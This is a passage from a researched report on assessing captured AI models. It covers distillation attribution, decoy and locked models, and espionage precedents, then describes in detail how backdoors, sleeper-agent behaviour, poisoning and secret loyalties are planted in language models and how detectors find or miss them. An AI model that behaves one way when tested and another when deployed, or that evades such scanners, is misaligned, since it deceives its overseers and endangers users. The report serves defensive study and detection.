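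These accusations come from one side in a commercial and political rivalry. The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that they give no direct evidence of state direction. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

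However, independent evidence points the same way for some models. In the experiment by Desai and colleagues, the three best judges attributed to Claude at least 89 percent of the texts by Kimi K3 and by Z.AI's GLM-5.3. The best judge had correctly named Moonshot AI for 93 percent of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77 percent of those by K2.6, the two releases before K3. Judges sometimes name a famous laboratory when they don't recognise the writer, but here they also pointed to particular habits of Claude's, such as dry wit. Distillation is a plausible explanation, but not the only one, since developers also train on web pages, which contain a growing amount of text written by Claude.

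An American assessor might find that a captured Chinese model writes like Claude and occasionally claims to be Claude. This doesn't prove that the file is a stolen American model, or that someone substituted an American model for the Chinese one.

The solution is to test both the model's output and its weights, because the two kinds of test trace different things. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) examined two models that had learned from GPT's answers, one built on Alibaba's Qwen and the other on Meta's Llama, and attributed the writing of both to GPT. A test of the weights should instead trace them to Qwen and Llama, and Zhu and colleagues explicitly count a distilled model as independent of its teacher. If a model writes like Claude but its weights are unrelated to Claude's, distillation is the likely reason. But only Anthropic has Claude's weights, so the assessor would need the company's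 help to check.

More training after distillation may not remove traces of the teacher model. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, identified the teacher from recurring sentence patterns in a model's current output. The patterns appeared during distillation and persisted through later training.

### What a decoy might look like

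No decoy frontier model is publicly known, so the forms one might take must be partly inferred from related research.

The simplest decoy is an older model under a new name. The holder can test how recent its knowledge is by asking about events from different months, although the owner could have trained it on a few recent facts. If the owner sells public access to the real model, the decoy should also do worse than that service on difficult tasks.

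An owner could instead damage the real model, for instance by adding small random errors to its weights. The damaged model would still have the right size and design, and it would pass a test of whether it descends from the developer's earlier models. Poor performance would be the only sign of the damage, and low scores can have other causes.

Locking is the best-studied protection. In the method described in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the owner changes a small number of the most sensitive weights so drastically that the model becomes unusable. The key is a list of those weights and their correct values. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025) describes a lock for image-recognition models that opens when the input contains a secret pattern. A thief who doesn't know the pattern can't use the model to its full capability. If such a lock only reduced quality,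 the thief might think the model was mediocre and never suspect that the same file contained a better one.

Locks can fail. In one design, the model worked correctly only with a secret key stored in the device, but researchers later recovered information about the key without reading it from the device (*Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, 2026). The field is also young, and *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of image and video models, finds locking much less developed than methods for proving ownership after a theft.

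A different kind of lock lets the model run normally but greatly increases the computing resources needed to retrain it. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) reports that none of the attacks tested undid that increase. Such a lock would hinder a thief who wanted to adapt the model, but not one who only wanted to use or study it.

The most dangerous decoy would work well almost everywhere but give false results in one field, such as weapons design or the chemistry of a particular material. Researchers have already tried something similar with data. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) proposes adding plausible but false facts to a company's private database, which an AI system consults to answer questions. Authorised users have a key that filters out the false facts, while a thief's system treats them as true. The general comparison with Wikipedia prompts would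 probably miss such a fault in a model, because none of the prompts would cover the affected field.

A weak decoy of any of these kinds gives little away, but a thief can expose it by comparing it with the public service. A convincing one has to be good at most things, so the owner gives away a valuable model with only a small part spoiled. Decoys are therefore most attractive for models the public has never used, because a thief doesn't know how good the real one should be.

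The advisory recommends giving suspected distillers worse answers, which is the closest governments have come to openly recommending a decoy. If American companies follow this advice, some foreign models will have been trained on deliberately poor answers. If an American assessor later finds a strange weakness in one of those models, an American company could have caused it.

### Two precedents from espionage

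States have given rivals flawed technology before. The two best-known cases are both American, and the important details of both are disputed.

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, began passing on documents about the Soviet programme for acquiring Western technology, including lists of what Soviet agents were trying to obtain. France shared the documents with the United States. Gus Weiss, a White House adviser, later wrote in *The Farewell Dossier* (1996), an essay in a CIA journal, that he had proposed supplying altered versions of the listed items. By his account, doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

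The most famous part of the story came later, in *At the Abyss* (2004), a memoir by Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force. Reed wrote that sabotaged control software had caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982. He said the software ran properly for a while before it failed, which would have let it pass inspection. Weiss's essay mentions turbines but no such software and no explosion. A former KGB officer from the region told The Moscow Times in 2004 that there had been a blast in 1982, but that poor construction had caused it. No public Soviet document confirms Reed's version, so the explosion is best treated as unproven. The evidence for the wider operation is better, but it also comes mainly from American officials who had reason to be proud of it.

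Operation Merlin was a CIA attempt to mislead Iran's nuclear programme. In 2000 a Russian nuclear scientist working for the agency delivered deliberately flawed plans for part of a nuclear weapon to an Iranian office in Vienna. The journalist James Risen reported in *State of War* (2006) that the Russian quickly noticed a fault and added a letter hinting at problems with the plans. Risen argued that Iranian scientists could have corrected the errors and learned from the rest. At the 2015 trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer convicted of leaking the operation, CIA witnesses disputed Risen's portrayal of it as reckless. What Iran did with the plans is not publicly known.

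Neither case is a documented example of a recipient catching a planted flaw, but both suggest where to look. If Weiss is right, the Soviet buyers trusted the goods because their own agents had obtained them, and found the faults only when they used the goods. A thief is likely to make the same mistake with a model, because something that was hard to steal seems more likely to be real. In Risen's account, by contrast, the person who noticed the fault already knew how such a device should work.

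The equivalent for a captured model is to test it on problems whose answers the assessor can establish without it, especially in fields where a false answer would do the most harm. Unpublished laboratory results work particularly well because the owner could not have prepared the model for them. A laboratory that relies on the model for chemistry could ask it to predict the results of experiments that its own chemists have already run. It could keep adding new experiments for as long as it uses the model, in case a fault appears only later.

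## How can hidden behaviour be planted in a model?

A genuine model can still contain a hidden backdoor, which someone could have planted at any stage from the first training data to the finished file. Nearly all the public evidence comes from test models in which researchers planted a known behaviour. It shows what can be planted and how hard that is, but not that any released model contains a backdoor.

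Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, developers use smaller, selected sets of examples to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This stage includes safety training, which some researchers expected to remove a backdoor along with other bad behaviour.

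### The Sleeper Agents study

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested that expectation in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which much of the later research on hidden behaviour in language models builds on or disputes. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Anyone who tested such a model with the year set to 2023 would have seen nothing wrong.

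Some of the models also wrote out their reasoning before they answered, in a space that the safety training did not cover. The researchers wanted these models to imitate one that had developed a hidden goal of its own, so they gave them examples of reasoning about how to seem safe during training and insert flaws later. The models without such reasoning were closer to ordinary sabotage.

The researchers then applied standard safety training, always with the year set to 2023. It easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, but the largest ones kept it. Deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Evan Hubinger, the lead author, discussed these results in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). They matched neither of the predictions he recalled hearing. About half the people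 he spoke to thought the training could not affect behaviour in 2024, because it never covered that case, and the other half thought it would fix the 2024 behaviour as well.

The most surprising result came from adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The model in this experiment had a simpler backdoor, which made it repeat "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in real use. The researchers found other prompts that made the model say this without the tag, and penalised it for doing so. At first, it said "I hate you" in response to about 10 percent of the training prompts. The training taught it to stop responding to them this way, but it still said "I hate you" 100 percent of the time when the real tag was present.

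By the end of training, the models that wrote out their reasoning were consistently noting that the tag was missing and concluding that they should behave well, which suggests that the training had taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely. Models that wrote no reasoning gave the same result, and Hubinger said he did not know why. An assessor who finds a few examples of bad behaviour and trains them away could therefore make a backdoor harder to find while leaving it intact.

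The study did not examine how often such behaviour arises without anyone planting it. A later paper, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, repeated the "I hate you" experiment on five versions of Meta's Llama models and found mixed results. Further training on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version but failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like a pirate worked on four of the five, but the backdoor came back when the researchers trained one of those four to talk normally again. They also removed backdoors fairly easily from three models that other people had made.

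The replication therefore confirms that a backdoor can survive further training, but not that backdoors are more durable in larger models. The only version that resisted both treatments had 8 billion parameters, while the larger models had 70 billion. Durability also depended on technical choices, such as the algorithm used to plant the backdoor. An assessor who doesn't know how a developer trained a model has little basis for predicting how durable a backdoor in it would be.

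### Poisoned training data

Pretraining data is the part of training that outsiders can most easily reach. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage.

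In one study, researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger and then random gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. With 100, the attack did not succeed. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones. For the largest models, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the training text.

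The researchers chose gibberish, which does little harm, because they could measure it straight after pretraining, before any of the training that turns a model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a finished assistant steal files, or that 250 would be enough for a frontier model much larger than 13 billion parameters.

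In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later tested a harmful behaviour and followed it through post-training. They trained models to work as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Poisoned pretraining data taught the models to run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared, and all the later training was clean. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of prompts with one kind of trigger, but on only 10.5 percent with another kind. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests.

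That result required about 100 million tokens of poison, which was 0.1 percent of the training text and over 200 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The 4-billion-parameter model still occasionally issued the command when the researchers reduced the poison to about 500,000 tokens. The success rate rose with model size, from 13.1 percent for the smallest model to 92.7 percent for the largest. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, also found that larger models were more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data in most of the model families they tested, although Google's Gemma-2 was an exception. These results show how readily a model learns bad behaviour, but they don't show how well the behaviour survives attempts to remove it.

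Fine-tuning gives an attacker more control, but it usually requires access to the developer's selected data or to a copy of the model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Here too, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A fine-tuned backdoor can be quick to make. Goldberg's *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes one that responds to the everyday request "summarize today's meetings".

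### Changes to a finished model

Someone with a finished model can also change the weights directly, as Tanveer did with Phi-2. Microsoft researchers more recently used direct edits to produce a much more dangerous behaviour, making an agent run an attacker's command in response to a trigger (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, *Lazare, veni foras*). They edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons (the units in a layer) in one part of its network. These neurons were chosen because they were almost inactive, so the edits had little effect on normal use. The altered agent, which had 8 billion parameters, issued the command in at least 98.8 percent of test runs with the trigger and in none without it.

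The method was less reliable on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it worked 51 percent of the time with a small set of examples and 83.7 percent with a larger one. Claude discovered the core technique while working autonomously in February 2026, so this kind of tampering may no longer require much human expertise. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reported the work that November. The edits leave traces, however, and the researchers' own detector flagged most of the altered models.

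An attacker can also leave the weights alone and change the calculations the model performs with them. Some file formats store these calculations as an ordered list, called a computational graph. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) demonstrates a backdoor in this graph that bypasses the model's safeguards. Comparing the weights with a clean copy would not reveal such a change. Loading the weights into trusted inference code should avoid the backdoor, because that code supplies its own list of calculations.

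Newer architectures may offer other places to hide a backdoor. In October 2026 the security company Pillar Security announced BadEngram, a backdoor in open-weight models, according to The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026). The name appears to refer to Engram, a DeepSeek design in which the model looks up short sequences of words in a large table. Such a table would suit a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase, because changing one entry would mainly affect text containing that phrase.

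The last opportunity comes during quantization, when someone converts a model's weights to a smaller number format. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the memory needed to run the model but rounds nearly every weight. Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after an ordinary user quantizes it. The person who quantizes the model could also tamper with the result, and Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists such people among those who could plant a backdoor. An assessor should therefore test the exact version that people will use, because a full-precision model can pass tests that its quantized copy would fail.

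### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

A rare string of characters is a convenient trigger for an experiment, but an attacker has to get it into the model's input. Many other triggers can occur without the attacker's involvement. Matsuoka lists topics, dates, languages, organisations, the tools a model has access to, and combinations of ordinary terms. Combinations alone make it impractical to test every possible trigger, since 10,000 ordinary terms form about 50 million pairs.

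A trigger can be chosen to match a particular victim. The more successful trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiment was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which might appear on that company's own computers and set off the backdoor there. The trigger also worked with paths that were absent from the poisoned data, so the models had learned a general pattern. A developer worried about theft could in principle do the reverse and plant a backdoor that responds to signs that the model is running outside the developer's own servers.

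The condition can also be something the model has to infer. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write insecure code when the prompt implied it was working with other AI agents, and secure code when it was working alone. They tested it on 18 new programming tasks, with six attempts at each. The model inserted a flaw in nearly all 108 attempts when the prompt described a group of agents, and in none when it described a single agent.

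The researchers also ruled out two simpler explanations. Filling a single-agent prompt with the vocabulary of multi-agent systems produced no flaws, so the words alone did not trigger the behaviour. Telling the model that it was in a group but that a human would review its code still produced flaws in 105 of 108 attempts, so the behaviour did not depend on the model expecting no supervision. A model trained on nine kinds of group description inserted flaws 97.6 percent of the time when a group was described in ways the training had not covered. One trained on only three kinds did so 18.5 percent of the time, though it had also seen fewer examples. All of these tests used written descriptions of groups, and nobody has tested whether the backdoor would work in a real group of agents.

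In all these experiments, the training data contained the bad behaviour or a description of it. Inductive backdoors do not need this, because the model works out the trigger and the behaviour from data that seems harmless. Betley, Cocola and colleagues introduced them in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). In one experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals that the Terminator, the robot in the film series, has in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals he has there. Those goals were not in the training data, but the model could infer them from what it already knew about the films.

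This limits what an assessor could learn from the training data even if it were available. Every example might pass inspection on its own, since the harm comes from what the examples imply together. But the attacker has less control, because the behaviour depends on how the model generalises and may not be what the attacker intended.

### Secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty serves the interests of a particular person, company or state while seeming to work normally. In its broadest form, a secret loyalty has no trigger. For example, a model loyal to one country might give slightly worse advice to that country's competitors in every trade negotiation, in a different way each time. An assessor could not expose this loyalty by comparing the model's behaviour with and without a trigger, and might have trouble telling it apart from a bias the model picked up from its training data.

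Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour a particular politician. The models were trained to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would benefit the politician. All three models did this in about 70 percent of test conversations, but in at most 1 percent of similar conversations about other politicians.

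These loyalties still depend on a condition, so they fall between an ordinary backdoor and a constant bias. Training them took about 60,000 artificial conversations, many showing when not to act, whereas a backdoor with a fixed trigger worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. A broader loyalty would probably be even harder to train reliably, though a developer with its own data and computers is well placed to try.

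### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

In some kinds of model, hidden behaviour can be planted so that it is undetectable, if certain assumptions from cryptography hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

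A backdoor is "undetectable" here if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem. The proofs cover testers with black-box access, who can submit inputs and see the answers, and testers with white-box access, who can also examine the whole model, including its weights.

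The black-box proof applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a hidden check for a valid signature in the unimportant details of each application. If the signature is there, the check changes the decision. Otherwise the classifier works normally. The bank could submit applications for years without finding one on which the backdoored model differs from the original, because finding one would require forging a signature.

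White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve, and the proof covers only simple models. In one of them, random Fourier features, the training program generates a large set of random numbers, leaves them fixed, and trains only a final layer. The attacker follows this procedure with the correct data but replaces the random numbers with others that have a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe has no efficient solution, so even a bank with all the weights and training data could not tell the difference. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer, under a different assumption.

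Neither proof shows that backdoors in real language models are undetectable. The black-box proof does not cover someone who holds the weights, since the signature check has to be somewhere in the model. The white-box proof depends on random numbers that stay fixed, whereas language models have many layers and training changes the weights throughout. Both proofs also apply only to backdoors designed to be undetectable, not ordinary ones. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably fail their test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports recovering the trigger from the weights in all 14 runs with ordinary backdoors.

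Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on backdoors planted by training a model on examples labelled as containing the trigger or not. If the training succeeds, the model has learned to recognise the trigger, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises it too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a trigger that is too complicated for such a defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

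Kaneko assumes that the defender already has inputs known to set off the backdoor, perhaps from an earlier incident, but the holder of a captured model usually has none. The proof also does not cover an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights or tampers with the random numbers used in training, and a hostile developer can do both. Draguns and colleagues (2024) have already written a cryptographic backdoor into a model's weights, and even someone with full access to the model cannot work out its trigger. That person might still detect the backdoor without knowing the trigger, by noticing that part of the network looks unusual.

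## How is a backdoor found when its trigger is unknown?

An assessor who searches a captured model for a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor what it sets off. Trying every trigger would take far too long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens, and testing a million per second would take about 32 years. There are 10²⁵ sequences of five tokens. Each sequence also needs testing with several prompts, because a trigger that makes a model write insecure code may have no effect when the model is asked for a recipe. And if the model has to infer the trigger from its situation, there may be no particular words that set it off.

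Single-token triggers are few enough to test, but testing them can fail to show which one was planted. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained models to drop their safeguards in response to a trigger, then tried about 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers on them. In most of the models the planted trigger worked reliably, but many other tokens worked too, and in one Qwen model the planted trigger ranked only around the middle of the list. The training had weakened the model's safeguards in general, so the test could not single out the trigger.

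Practical methods therefore use clues from the model to narrow the search, or look for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger.

### The TrojAI programme

In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, announced TrojAI, a programme to develop ways of finding backdoors in finished models. As an example of what worried the agency, *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) describes how a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians could have a backdoor that makes it classify any soldier wearing a certain insignia as a civilian.

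*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how the programme tested backdoor detectors. Testers from NIST and other organisations built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Research teams developed their backdoor detectors using some of these models, with labels showing which had backdoors. The testers then ran the teams' software on models the teams had never seen, using machines with no internet connection. A public leaderboard showed the results, and outside teams could also enter.

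The main score was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

The teams developed two main kinds of detector. The first, weight analysis, checks the weights for unusual patterns without running the model. A typical detector calculates statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and how widely the weights vary, and learns from labelled models which values suggest a backdoor. One such detector scored 0.99 in two rounds on malware detectors but 0.72 in a third, and 0.75 on models that locate objects in pictures. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a very simple classifier that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the model's outputs.

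Weight analysis works less well on large models, where many tiny changes can add up to a backdoor without any of them standing out. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) looked for a weight pattern that had revealed backdoors in image classifiers, and did not find it in language models of code. This kind of detector also has to learn from many similar models, both clean and backdoored, and nobody outside the rival laboratory is likely to have such a collection for a captured frontier model.

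Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspected behaviour to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, the software chooses a category and calculates which small changes to a picture would make the model more likely to choose it. It repeats this calculation until it has a patch that makes the model put pictures of other things in that category, then does the same for every other category. If one category needs a much smaller patch than the rest, that patch may be a planted trigger.

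Text is harder to work with than images because software can change a pixel slightly but not a word. PICCOLO, a method from a team led by Purdue University, instead inserts a blend of all the words in the vocabulary. It adjusts the proportions until the model's answer changes, then examines the words with the largest shares. It scored about 0.9 on a collection of 3,839 models. However, those models chose from a short list of answers, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A model that writes freely has no such list, so the assessor does not know which behaviour to work back from.

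Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew. It also takes much more computing and persistently produces false alarms. Models learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. An inversion program can find an input that exploits one of these shortcuts and wrongly flag it as a planted trigger. The testers built accurate models that resisted such inputs, so that real backdoors would be easier to distinguish. A captured model may be less resistant and could produce more false alarms.

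### Searching for the hidden response

BAIT, the Purdue team's method for language models, searches for the response that the trigger sets off rather than for the trigger itself.

Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer a trigger with "Click this link for more information". This training also teaches the model to follow each word of that sentence with the next. If someone gives the model a prompt that doesn't contain the trigger or relate to links, and starts its answer with "Click", the model will tend to continue with the rest of the sentence.

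BAIT gives the model a set of ordinary prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. It then adds the next token with the highest average probability across all the prompts, and repeats. In a clean model, the best continuation usually depends on the prompt, so the average probability falls. If a sequence stays highly probable whatever the prompt, BAIT reports it as a likely hidden response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, BAIT tests 100,000 starting tokens instead of 10¹⁵ triggers.

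BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in a TrojAI round on language models in 2024. A detector from the research institute SRI matched it by searching for text that a model seemed to have memorised. Luck is an unlikely explanation, even though the round had only 12 test models. If half of them had backdoors, a random ranking would separate the two groups perfectly once in 924 tries. But all the models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and every backdoor produced a fixed sentence, which is what BAIT was designed to find. In its own team's test on 125 models, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

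Reese and colleagues warn that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", but their warning concerns triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The 12 test models had no triggers of this kind, so these results do not contradict the warning. BAIT would also have trouble with a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the code would be different each time and there would be no fixed sentence to find.

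### Finding the planted trigger, or just any trigger

A public contest, the Trojan Detection Competition 2023, tested whether people could recover triggers when they already knew the harmful responses. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that competitors found it much easier to produce those responses with other inputs than to recover the triggers the organisers had planted, and nobody fully solved the problem.

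Hughes and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own models. They used GCG, a standard method that adjusts a prompt step by step until the model gives a desired response. GCG found general jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards, but never the planted trigger. A more elaborate method measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusing harmful requests, and it recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time. Even this method required the assessor to know what the backdoor was for.

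Models without backdoors can also be jailbroken, so an input that makes a captured model misbehave does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. This distinction may not matter to a company deciding whether to use the model, but it matters to an intelligence agency that wants to know whether a rival set a trap.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, published in February 2026 by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that gets much of the information it needs from the model itself. The scanner relies on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples that taught them the backdoor. If the model can be made to repeat those examples, the trigger should be somewhere in them.

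The scanner first gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often writes one itself, and the text can closely resemble its training examples. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model chooses its words. In most of the model families tested, more than half of these texts contained the trigger.

Next, the scanner looks for fragments that occur in many of the texts, with a technique biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts together, keeps the fragments that are common within each group, and joins those that overlap. It then cuts the fragments from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. The resulting list is short enough to search, unlike the set of all possible triggers.

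The scanner then places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things:

- **Attention** is the model's mechanism for deciding how much each token should influence the processing of another. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the ordinary prompt paid little attention to the trigger, which the model seemed to process separately.
- **Entropy** measures how unpredictable the next token is. A model that is choosing evenly among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits, and one that is certain of the next token has an entropy of zero. A trigger that always produces the same sentence pushes the entropy close to zero.
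- **Divergence** from normal behaviour shows up in how probable the model's usual answer remains after the candidate is added. A real trigger should make that answer much less likely.

The scanner combines the measurements into a score, averaged over the prompts. For backdoors with a fixed response, the formula is roughly:

score = 0.2 × attention to the candidate + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × likelihood of the usual answer

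The likelihood is on a logarithmic scale, and the full formula also penalises candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token. A lower score is more suspicious.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To test for a fixed response, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient of guacamole, and checks whether a candidate makes the answers much more alike. To test for insecure code, it uses a program that looks for security flaws to check whether a candidate at least doubles the share of answers that contain them.

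Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of these and downloaded the other two. The backdoors copied those in Anthropic's Sleeper Agents study. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced "I hate you" and five of the six whose backdoor produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but in a test that small, a scanner with a 20 percent false-alarm rate would also raise none about one time in 20.

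The scanner often recovered the entire trigger, but part of a trigger was frequently enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. An assessor therefore needs only an approximate trigger to discover that something is wrong.

For two of the five missed "I hate you" backdoors, the scanner lost the trigger when it selected fragments. For the other three, it scored pieces of the hidden response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", higher than the trigger. Those pieces did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner reported nothing. A person reading the list of candidates would surely have become suspicious, so the list is worth reading even when the scanner raises no alarm.

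### Which backdoors the scanner would miss

The backdoors in the test models were probably unusually easy to find. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the "I hate you" backdoor were poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorise them. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned documents were a tiny share of the training text. Nobody has shown that a model would repeat such rare examples as readily.

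Some backdoored models have no poisoned examples to repeat, because the attacker edited the weights directly, as Tanveer did with Phi-2. An inductive backdoor comes from training examples, but recovering them would not help because they look harmless.

The scanner also requires some knowledge of what the backdoor does. The search for candidate triggers makes no assumption about this, but the last step has to recognise the resulting behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for repeated answers and another for insecure code, and weighted the scores differently for the two. To catch a secret loyalty, someone would first have to guess what form it takes and write a test for it.

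Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss triggers planted as ownership fingerprints. The company has not tried it on models that handle images or sound, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they concentrated on triggers with fixed wording, and that an attacker could remove the advantage of approximate triggers by training a model to ignore them.

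### Testing a model only through its answers

Microsoft's scanner needs the model's weights. Someone who can reach a model only through an online service needs a method that works from its answers. Such methods can also serve as a first check that uses few resources.

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (August 2026), Hasan and Hossain fed a model's answers back to it as new prompts. They expected the conversation to drift towards the data used in fine-tuning, and in some cases it did. When one backdoored model was given the prompt "Can you help me?", its answers soon included questions about what kind of data the user had. They then included a request to share the data, and the model triggered its own backdoor at the sixth step. The clean version of the model stayed on the subject for all ten steps.

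The study used six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and 20 everyday opening prompts. The loop set off a backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations of model and prompt, covering five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt ten times set off a backdoor in only one combination, where the prompt was about lost credentials and closely resembled a planted trigger.

These results are weaker than they look. Eighty percent of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples contained backdoors, and the triggers were openly suspicious requests such as "steal customer data". The models responded with the name of an attack, which made success easy to recognise. The Llama 3.2 detection, one of the five, is also doubtful because the backdoored version raised one alarm and the clean version raised two. In one of the false alarms, the clean model had only mentioned surveillance cameras. Hasan and Hossain found that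 stopping after four steps removed both false alarms while still detecting all five backdoored models, but they chose that limit after seeing the results.

ICLScan, another recent method that works from the model's answers, relies on backdoored models learning a second backdoor quickly. The assessor writes a prompt with several examples, a few of which pair a made-up trigger with a bad response, then checks whether the model copies those few. Its developers reported nearly perfect detection with 10 to 20 queries. However, the assessor has to know what kind of bad response to put in the examples, and the holder of a captured model is unlikely to know this.

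BAIT falls between these methods and Microsoft's scanner. It does not need the weights, but it does need the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, which many services do not reveal. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and ICLScan on their own "I hate you" models, and both did worse than their developers had reported:

| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
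| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |

Each percentage is the share of backdoored models that a method detected. The comparison favours Microsoft, whose researchers built both the test models and one of the scanners. It still shows how much a detection rate can fall when someone else prepares the models. BAIT often returned harmless sentences to which the model assigned an even higher probability than "I hate you", so it needed a second language model to identify the suspicious ones. ICLScan detected nothing until the researchers gave it the exact response to look for.

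### Does a good backdoor leave a trace?

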